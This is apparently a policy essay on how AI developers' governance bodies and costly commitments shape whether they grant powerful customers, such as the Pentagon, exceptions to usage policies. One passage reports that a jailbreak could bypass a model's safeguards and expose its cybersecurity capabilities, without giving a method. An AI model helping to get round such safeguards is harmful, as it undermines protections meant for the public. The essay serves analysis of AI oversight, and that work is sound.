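According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, Anthropic's directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit purpose if the trust's share passed to someone with no commitment to Anthropic's mission.

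### Whether trustees would judge better

Anthropic designed its trust so that trustees would have no financial interest in the company. This removes one source of bias, but trustees still depend on managers to tell them about a customer's request. OpenAI's directors learned that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the required review only because an employee happened to mention it. If a customer's request concerns a secret military operation, trustees also need a security clearance to read it.

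Trustees may also share the managers' views. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes the law professor Kevin Frazier, who called choosing five people for such consequential decisions "a gamble of sorts" on their character. Anthropic's founders helped select the first trustees, which Frazier said could preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. The trustees must also notify a board committee that includes Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, before they appoint a new trustee, though notice is much weaker than a veto.

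Trustees and managers may agree for reasons unrelated to money. A trustee who believes, as Dario Amodei does, that AI should help defend democracies might approve an intelligence exception without considering the revenue. The trustees' expertise also matters. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety, and only one of the four current trustees is a scientist.

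Trustees with no personal financial stake may still care about sales. They may believe that Anthropic can pursue its mission only if it remains a leading developer, which requires enormous spending on computing. A trustee who believes this would see the revenue lost by refusing a large customer as harm to the mission. Trustees could also be too strict, since they lose nothing themselves if they deny a hospital a useful and harmless exception.

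Tech Policy Press also objects that private companies should not settle basic questions of national security. Moving the decision from executives to trustees does not answer this objection, even if the trustees have excellent judgment, because voters choose neither group.

### OpenAI's foundation and safety committee

OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 left the non-profit OpenAI Foundation in control of the commercial business. The attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed the change. Stokel-Walker describes two important terms in OpenAI's memorandum with California:

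- The foundation can appoint and remove every director of the commercial company.
- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to safety procedures and can halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds.

On paper, the foundation has more power over OpenAI than the trust has over Anthropic, since the trust chooses only four of seven directors. But the foundation is less independent of sales. It owns 26% of OpenAI, so its wealth rises and falls with the company's value, whereas the trust's share in Anthropic carries no right to profits.

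Many of the same people also sit on both of OpenAI's boards. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that this overlap made it "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Aprill still considered the agreement stronger than earlier proposals, which would have limited the non-profit mainly to distributing grants.

Not all of the foundation's directors sit on the commercial board. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, serves only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, who joined the foundation's board in September 2026, attends commercial board meetings as an observer without a vote. Both can therefore assess a model without owing a director's duties to the commercial company's shareholders.

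Under OpenAI's safety framework, an internal group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards. The chief executive or a designated substitute then decides whether the model is safe enough to release, and that decision stands unless the committee steps in. The committee's powers cover releases and safety procedures, so they are poorly suited to customers' requests. If a police force wanted an exception to track protest organisers with a model already on sale, the committee would have no release to halt. It might have more say if OpenAI planned to build the force a version that refused fewer requests.

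The foundation's commitments could also change. A person quoted by Fortune said they would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement, should its structure make it hard to sell shares at a good price.

### What happened when OpenAI's board used its power

OpenAI's non-profit board used its strongest power on 17 November 2023, when it dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Employees revolted, investors put heavy pressure on the board, and Altman returned four days later. Most of the directors who had voted for the dismissal then left the board.

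A later independent review found that the directors had acted because of a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about safety. The case is therefore weak evidence about whether an independent board would refuse a customer, but better evidence about the limits of formal authority. The directors had a clear right to remove Altman, but they could not keep the company running without its staff and funding. In terms of the earlier test, because of employees and investors, the board could expect to lose more by holding firm than by giving in.

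Dismissing a chief executive is also a clumsy way to settle a question about one contract. Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the any-lawful-use clause. Trustees who disagreed with Amodei's answer would hardly have had time to choose new directors and have them change it.

### Developers inside ordinary companies

Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI's parent, SpaceX, have no comparable trust or foundation above their boards. Their shareholders elect the directors and generally want profits, though the directors can lawfully turn down a sale they think would harm the business.

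Control by co-founders, as at Anthropic, is much more common than a trust like Anthropic's. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta through shares with extra votes, and Lichtenberg reports that 41% of the companies that went public in the US in 2025 had more than one class of shares. A founder with a secure majority can lose a customer without fearing that shareholders will retaliate. But that founder is equally free to agree with the customer, as Meta did when it opened Llama to US defence agencies.

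A company can refuse a military customer without independent governance, at least when little of its revenue is at stake, as Google did over Project Maven and Microsoft did with Unit 8200. Independent governance also doesn't guarantee that a company will keep a rule. A non-profit board controlled OpenAI when the company deleted its ban on military use in January 2024.

### Whether these bodies have decided a customer's request

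No public record shows the Long-Term Benefit Trust deciding a customer's request, an exception or a revision of the usage policy, which is consistent with its formal role. Anthropic describes the trust's job as selecting directors and advising the board and the company's leaders. According to Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy under the prospectus. They may well have given private advice about the Pentagon, but it would not have been binding.

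The timing also makes it hard to credit the trust with Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's demand. Kingston, a business ethics professor, notes that directors chosen by the trust became a majority of the board only with an appointment announced on 14 April 2026. By then Anthropic had refused the demand and withdrawn its commitment to pause. Since April it has relaxed its data retention rule and made some parts of its usage policy looser and others stricter. These few decisions show no clear change in how Anthropic treats customers, and directors chosen by the trust may have influenced the earlier decisions before they held a majority.

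Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee. In October, its members were Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, both chosen by the trust. No public record shows the committee ruling on an exception for a customer, and Frazier could not find a clear statement in the prospectus of who has the final say on releasing a dangerous model.

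OpenAI's February 2026 agreement with the Pentagon was an obvious candidate for independent review, but there is no public evidence that the OpenAI foundation or its safety committee approved, amended or opposed it. Aprill notes that OpenAI has to publish little about how it governs itself, so the lack of a record is only weak evidence that no one reviewed the agreement.

### Committees, disclosure and separate staff

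A developer could protect decisions about customers without redesigning its whole board. Three narrower arrangements would address the way exceptions come about.

A small exception committee, whose members' pay did not depend on sales, would have to approve any contract term that relaxed the usage policy. It would be told the proposed use, the safeguards and how well the developer could monitor the customer, but not the price. It would give written reasons for its decisions and set an expiry date for each exception. Any request it did not answer would count as refused, so a manager could not get an exception by waiting.

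OpenAI already requires its own approval before national security and law enforcement uses, so it would only need to move that approval to a more independent group. Anthropic could give the task to its safety and risk committee. Either group would need some members with security clearances, who often come from the defence world and could bring back the problem of shared views. Urgent requests would also need a faster procedure that customers could not use routinely.

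A committee can also help negotiators. A manager who cannot grant an exception can truthfully say so to the police force, which then gains little by pressing that manager harder. This works only if the chief executive cannot quietly overrule the committee.

A developer could publish a register of the exceptions it makes to its policies, listing the rule it relaxed, the type of customer, the permitted use and the expiry date. Suppose an exception would cost the developer $20 million if it stayed secret and $80 million if the public knew. A customer with $50 million of leverage would get the exception only if it stayed secret. Disclosure would therefore affect whether the developer grants an exception, as well as informing outsiders about it.

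Governments will object to register entries that reveal secret work, and even a description like "a national intelligence agency" may identify the customer when there are only a few such agencies it could be. A developer could delay those entries or show them only to its trustees. A public register might also prompt other customers to ask for the same exception. The developer could cite that prospect as a reason to refuse the first request, but it could also end up granting the exception to everyone.

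A developer could separate sales from policy by having sales staff pass on customers' requests and having policy staff, whose pay did not depend on revenue, decide them. Many banks divide lending in a similar way, so that the person who finds a borrower does not approve the loan. Policy staff would also log every request, including those they refused. The log could help distinguish leverage from persuasion by showing whether small customers received the same answer to the same argument.

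This separation of sales from policy is weakest against the customers with the most leverage. A regional police force might deal with a salesperson, but the Pentagon negotiated directly with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. A chief executive is responsible for both revenue and policy, so decisions on requests that reach that level need the backing of a committee or board.

### Independence and the powers of a state

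Independent directors can change how a developer weighs the downsides of conceding to a large customer, but they can do almost nothing about the losses a government can impose by designating the developer a security risk or restricting its products.

When the government imposed export controls in June 2026, it gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down its Fable and Mythos models, according to unnamed sources in Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026). Even if the directors, most of them chosen by the trust, had voted unanimously to keep selling the models, Anthropic would still have had to obey.

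The same sources said that the government acted after Amazon warned officials of a jailbreak that could bypass Fable's safeguards and expose its cybersecurity capabilities. This account gives the government a security reason for the controls and makes a link to the contract dispute less likely. It also means that Amazon, a business partner with no vote at Anthropic, helped prompt the withdrawal of Anthropic's most advanced models. Amazon may have been acting responsibly, since it was selling those models to its own customers, but no share structure at Anthropic could have prevented it from going to the government.

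## Commitments that are costly to reverse

Independent directors can change how a developer weighs a customer's request. The developer can also give itself a reason to refuse by making a promise and arranging in advance to lose something if it breaks it. In the earlier test for leverage, that loss adds to C, what the developer loses by conceding. The promise holds under pressure only while C is greater than L, the expected loss from refusing.

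### Why giving up options can help a negotiator

Schelling argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) that negotiators can gain power over an opponent by limiting their own choices. The essay became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), which Myerson credits with a fundamental influence on game theory in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (2009).

Schelling's example is a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants to pay $16,000. The seller knows this, so the buyer's refusal to go higher isn't convincing. The buyer then makes an enforceable bet with a third party that forfeits $5,000 if the price exceeds $16,000. Any higher price would now cost the buyer over $21,000 in total, more than the house is worth to them, so the seller can take $16,000 or lose the sale.

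The buyer's bet with a third party works only if the seller knows about it and the buyer cannot cancel it. The second condition is hard to meet, because the seller can offer the third party a small sum to release the buyer. The third party has reason to accept, since it will get nothing if the house sells for $16,000. Bets with many people are harder to undo, because the seller would have to negotiate with all of them.

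Negotiators can also stake their reputation on a promise, but this works only if both the promise and the outcome are public. An AI developer that has publicly refused the same use to every army can argue that giving in to one would weaken its position with the others. It loses that argument if the exception can be kept secret, so customers have a reason to ask for confidentiality.

Schelling also describes how to help an opponent out of a promise by persuading them that it doesn't apply. This is easier when the promise is vague. The police force in the earlier example uses this tactic when it describes tracking protest organisers as anonymised trend analysis.

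*Credible Commitments* (Williamson, 1983) distinguishes commitments, which are reciprocal acts that protect a relationship, from threats, which are one-sided attempts to gain an advantage. Williamson calls what a party puts at risk a hostage. For example, a ministry could pay in advance for adapting a model to its secure network, and the developer could deposit money that the ministry keeps if the developer tightens its rules during the contract. Each side would then lose something by using the other's dependence to demand new terms.

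### A promise that holds and a threat that breaks it

In the earlier worked example, the developer had reason to give way to the ministry because L, at $140 million, was greater than C, at $80 million.

Suppose that, before the ministry asked, the developer had promised its hospital customers never to let anyone use its models to track people without their consent. If it breaks the promise, it must refund the hospitals $100 million in total.

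| Amounts in $ million | No promise | Promise | Promise, but a more serious threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the ministry retaliates | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Expected loss from refusing, L | 140 | 140 | 280 |
| Cost of conceding, C | 80 | 180 | 180 |
| Reason to concede? | Yes | No | Yes |

With the promise in place, the developer has reason to concede only if the chance of retaliation is at least about one in three, rather than one in seven. But if the ministry makes its threat serious enough, the developer concedes anyway and also owes the refunds, leaving it $100 million worse off than if it had promised nothing. The hospitals get some compensation, but the people the ministry tracks get none.

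### Devices from weakest to strongest

Developers can make promises in several ways, listed below by how tightly each binds them. The order is approximate, since a well-drafted contract may bind a developer more tightly than a badly drafted law.

| Device | Who can enforce it | What reversal costs the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Pledge in a blog post | No one | Embarrassment |
| Published policy | Regulators or customers, if the developer misleads them | Little if it announces the change, more if it hides it |
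| Safety framework required by law | A regulator or attorney general | A public explanation, or a fine if it ignores the framework |
| Contract with a third party | The third party | The agreed payment or lost business |
| Safeguard under the developer's control | The developer | Engineering work and delay |
| Limit shared by several developers | The other developers, if competition law allows it | Its standing with them |
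| Law that binds the buyer | Courts and the legislature | The developer cannot reverse it |

A company can withdraw a pledge made in a blog post in a day, as Google did with its pledge on weapons and surveillance. Anthropic's commitment to pause was part of a formal safety framework, but the company could still withdraw it by publishing a new version.

### The White House pledges

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including to test models, protect them from theft and report their limitations. Nine more companies signed later. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined what all 16 had done to meet the commitments.

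The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They gave each company a point for every indicator that its own published documents showed it had met by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 76% of the scores. The whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple, the last to sign, scored 13%. The seven original signatories averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed in September 2023.

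Protection of model weights, the files that contain a trained model, had the lowest score. Eleven companies got no points for it, and the top score was 67%. The paper gives two averages for this commitment, 17% and 22.9%, but only 17% is consistent with those scores.

Some high scores are also misleading. The average for marking AI-generated audio and images was 92%, partly because companies that made no such models met the indicators automatically. Among the eight that did make them, the average was 84%.

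The scores measure disclosure, so a company that protected its models well but published nothing about it would have scored zero. They also don't show whether the pledges changed companies' behaviour. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, for example, but they would probably have done so anyway to attract customers. The White House had set up no system for monitoring the pledges, and more than a year later outsiders often could not tell whether a company had kept them. Wang and colleagues recommend precise commitments that suit each company's business and that the public can check.

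### What consumers did after the Pentagon agreements

The public can punish a developer for breaking a promise even when no one can sue over it. OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February 2026 is a useful test of how strongly people react, although OpenAI had dropped its ban on military use two years earlier and so was not breaking a current promise.

The next day, US deletions of the ChatGPT app rose by 295%, according to IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Users Revolt*. Politis' *ChatGPT Uninstalls in US Surge 295% After DoD Partnership Announcement* reports that new US downloads fell by 13% that day and a further 5% the day after. One-star reviews of the app in Apple's store grew by 775% (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

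Anthropic gained users by refusing. Invezz's *ChatGPT uninstalls surge as OpenAI defence deal fuels app backlash* (2026) cites one estimate that US downloads of Claude rose by 37% on 27 February and 51% the next day, and another that the second rise was 88%. Claude passed ChatGPT in daily US downloads for the first time and became the most popular free iPhone app in the US and six other countries.

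These are large changes in daily activity, but they don't show how many paying customers OpenAI lost. If 1,000 people deleted ChatGPT on a typical day, about 4,000 did so that Saturday, out of hundreds of millions of users. Many of those who deleted it probably paid nothing. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) reports that "quitGPT", an Instagram account for the boycott, gained only about 10,000 followers by its operator's count.

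The Pentagon agreement was worth up to $200 million, according to *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). If the Pentagon spent that over two years, it would equal OpenAI's revenue from about 420,000 subscriptions at $20 a month over the same period. A boycott could therefore lose OpenAI more revenue than the contract brings in, but it would have to last much longer than a weekend.

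OpenAI amended the agreement on 2 March, during the backlash, to ban intentional domestic surveillance. The timing suggests that public anger contributed to the change, but OpenAI may also have been responding to lawyers' criticism of the original wording. Anthropic's gains offset only a little of the cost of its refusal, because consumers supply a small part of its revenue.

Staff can also make it harder for a developer to concede to a customer, as they did at Google over Project Maven. But Google's 2026 contract with the Pentagon suggests that a developer cannot rely on staff to do this for every concession.

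### Published policies and legally required frameworks

A published policy has some legal force because consumer protection law forbids companies from deceiving their customers. If a developer told the public that it banned tracking people while secretly letting every police force do it, a regulator could bring a case. The developer can avoid this by announcing the change first. It may not need to announce the change if it has already said that it may grant exceptions, as Anthropic and OpenAI both have. The law therefore does little to stop a developer from dropping a rule, as long as the developer doesn't lie about it.

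California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, part of SB 53, requires large developers of the most capable models to publish a safety framework for catastrophic risks and comply with it. It also forbids materially false statements about compliance, except reasonable ones made in good faith.

A developer can still change its framework at any time. It has 30 days after a material change to publish the new version and a justification, so it could give in to a customer weeks before disclosing the change.

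The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* caps the fine for ignoring the framework at $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue. Anthropic earned that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. An earlier draft set the maximum at $10 million, according to the California Assembly's analysis of the bill, which Anthropic supported. The fine alone is too small to deter a leading developer, but a lawsuit could also make embarrassing documents public.

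SB 53 offers even less protection when the customer is the US government. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes "lawful activity of the federal government" (California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025)). It also covers only harms above a threshold of fifty deaths or a billion dollars in damage (LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*), so most surveillance falls outside it.

Exceptions for a single customer can also go undisclosed. When a developer releases a new model, it must publish any "generally applicable" restrictions on the model's use. A term that applies to only one ministry isn't generally applicable, and the developer may redact documents to protect national security.

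The EU's AI Act carries larger penalties. It requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and developers that sign a voluntary code of practice agree to set out how they will do this in a safety framework. Fines can reach 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On Anthropic's 2025 revenue, 3% would be about $138 million, enough to change the result in the worked example. But the fines apply only to breaches of the Act's requirements, and loosening a usage policy is not in itself a breach. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

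### Contracts with third parties

A developer can give other customers a contractual right that they would give up only if it paid them, such as the hospitals' right to refunds in the worked example. However, American courts may refuse to enforce an agreed payment far larger than the other side's likely loss, and a hospital may lose very little when a police force tracks protesters.

A customer's right to cancel its contract may be easier to enforce. Anthropic could let businesses with minimum-spend contracts cancel them if it ever permitted mass surveillance. The cost of conceding would then depend on how many businesses cared enough to cancel.

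The customer asking for the exception could try to buy off the others, as the seller does in Schelling's example. Paying one hospital to waive its right would be easy, but paying several hundred would be slow and hard to keep secret. This kind of commitment works best when many unconnected customers hold the right and the contract defines the forbidden use precisely.

### Safeguards the developer controls

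If a developer runs its model on its own computers, it can block a forbidden use without going to court. OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon relies on this.

Control mainly protects the developer from a customer that breaks the agreement. It does less to stop the developer from giving in, because its engineers may be able to switch off a filter in minutes. Refusals trained into the model take longer to remove, and that delay can help the developer resist an ultimatum. Similarly, a purchasing agent has a stronger bargaining position when the directors who set the maximum price cannot meet for months. A developer with three days to answer could truthfully say that it could not deliver an unrestricted model in time, though the customer could then demand a promise to deliver one later.

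A government can also take control away from the developer, as the White House's June memorandum may do for national security systems.

### Limits that developers share

If every leading developer kept the same ban, a customer that objected to it could not switch to a rival, as the Pentagon did when it turned to xAI and OpenAI. A government that punished one developer for the ban would also have no better supplier to use instead.

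Competitors take a legal risk when they agree on such a ban, because US antitrust law restricts agreements between rivals, including agreements not to deal with a customer. Good intentions may not be a defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that barred its members from competing on price, rejecting its argument that competitive bidding would endanger public safety. A court might be more lenient about a ban on one use of AI, which is different from a ban on price competition, but a developer's lawyers would still be concerned.

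Developers can lawfully adopt the same limit if each decides independently. They can also share technical knowledge, as the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, already do. But the shared limit can collapse as soon as one developer sees a chance to win the others' business by dropping it. A government could solve this by writing the limit into law or explicitly permitting developers to agree on it, though this would help little when that government is the customer asking them to remove the limit.

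### Laws that bind the buyer

When the law forbids the buyer from using AI in a particular way, an any-lawful-use clause no longer permits that use. The developer does not have to risk its business by refusing it, and a rival cannot win the contract by agreeing to it.

A statute is harder to reverse than the Pentagon's own rules, because only Congress can change it. The Pentagon can rewrite its rules itself, as it was told to do in the June memorandum.

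Anthropic's refusal seems to have encouraged legislation. Within two weeks, Axios' *Dems drafting AI guardrails for autonomous weapons, domestic spying* (2026) reported that Senate Democrats were drafting limits on the two uses at issue.

The *AI Guardrails Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill from Senator Elissa Slotkin, would ban the Pentagon from using AI to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would also ban the Pentagon from using AI to monitor people in the United States without an "individualized, articulable legal basis", wherever the data came from. This would settle the earlier case of purchased location data, because the Pentagon could not use AI to search a file of five hundred phones without a legal reason for each person.

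The bill is less clear about autonomous weapons. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision" over lethal force, and similar wording in the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 already leaves room for argument. The defence secretary could also waive this limit, though not the other two bans, for up to a year at a time after certifying that extraordinary circumstances require it and that the weapon makes no more errors than trained human operators.

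The bill contains no penalty and no express right for anyone to sue. If the Pentagon broke the surveillance ban in secret, a court might never hear of it. The ban also protects only people in the United States. Rosen notes that Anthropic's and OpenAI's agreements did not ban mass surveillance of foreigners either. At the end of August, Modern Action, a service that tracks legislation, still listed the bill as in committee.

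The annual defence bill is a second route. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a version that would require autonomous weapons to let humans supervise and stop them, and to keep records of how they select targets, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). It would also write the Pentagon's existing review process into law and ban AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. But it is less specific about domestic surveillance than other Democratic proposals, and it urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies. The House version is sparser and leaves more to the Pentagon.

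Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) compares six Senate bills on military AI and finds that none fully defines meaningful human control. An officer who has seconds to approve each of hundreds of targets might satisfy some of the bills' requirements. Responsible Statecraft reports that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would not restrict semi-autonomous, non-lethal or "defensive" systems, and the Pentagon could try to describe many weapons in those terms.

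By mid-October the full House had passed its version of the defence bill, but the Senate's version had passed only in committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). The strongest device on the list is still mostly a proposal, and Congress may weaken or remove the AI provisions.

### Locking in mistakes

Making a promise expensive to break also makes it expensive to correct if it was badly written. If OpenAI had owed its other customers $100 million for changing its old ban on "military and warfare", it might have kept barring armies from using ChatGPT for purchase orders, even though that restriction protected no one.

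Developers often add an escape clause in case a commitment proves mistaken, but a customer that wants a quick change will push the developer to use it. A notice period is a better compromise. A developer could promise to announce any loosening of a rule a year in advance, while remaining free to tighten its rules immediately. It could still correct a mistake within a year, but it couldn't satisfy a customer that demanded looser rules at once. The notice would also give other customers, staff and legislators time to object.

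A narrow promise carries less risk than a broad one. If Anthropic had promised never to work with armed forces instead of adopting its two narrow bans, and had later decided that AI should help defend democracies, it would have had much more to regret.

### Provoking a harsher threat

Schelling warned that both sides can commit to positions they cannot abandon and so fail to reach an agreement. If a developer raises C, a customer can also respond by raising L, as the ministry does in the last column of the worked example. A government has more ways to do this than any private customer, so the only effect of a promise backed by $100 million may be that officials make larger threats.

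Harsher threats have limits, though. The threatener often loses by carrying them out, and Schelling points out that a threat can be too large to be believed. Courts can also block the threatened action, as a California judge did with most of the measures against Anthropic.

If a developer is visibly committed to a rule before a customer makes a threat, the customer knows that the threat will probably end the relationship without changing the rule. If the developer commits only afterwards, the customer may already have staked its reputation on winning. Anthropic's two bans were in place long before the Pentagon's ultimatum, but the Pentagon made its threat anyway, perhaps because it doubted that Anthropic would keep them or because it had other suppliers and could manage if the relationship ended. A developer that could not survive the customer's worst plausible response should not make such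 a commitment, because it will probably break it.

### Spreading revenue across customers

A developer can lower L instead of raising C. Schelling notes that people who share a risk with others before a threat arrives may become so hard to hurt that threatening them is pointless. A developer can get a similar effect by ensuring that no customer can take away much of its revenue.

A developer assessing its dependence on a customer has to count the revenue that customer can influence as well as what the customer pays. Suppose the developer in the worked example had found enough other buyers to cut the contractors' share of its revenue from 20% to 5%, with total revenue and the waiting list unchanged. If the ministry and its contractors all left, the developer could resell all the freed capacity at a 5% discount and would lose $35 million instead of $560 million. It would then have reason to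 refuse even if retaliation were certain, because conceding would still cost $80 million.

Diversification has practical advantages over a promise. The developer doesn't need to announce it, it doesn't lock in a bad rule, and it creates no public commitment that a customer could push the developer to break. But the developer may have to turn down a large order or spend heavily to win many small ones, which a young company short of money may be unable to afford.

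A broad customer base doesn't protect a developer when many customers want the same thing, as they did with Anthropic's data retention rule. It also doesn't protect a developer from a government that can take its models off the market entirely. Selling in more countries helps only if export rules allow it.

A developer with thousands of small customers may still relax a rule to win a new contract, as OpenAI seems to have done in 2024. A developer with many customers can afford to lose some business by keeping its rules, but only a commitment gives it a reason to keep them when it would rather not.
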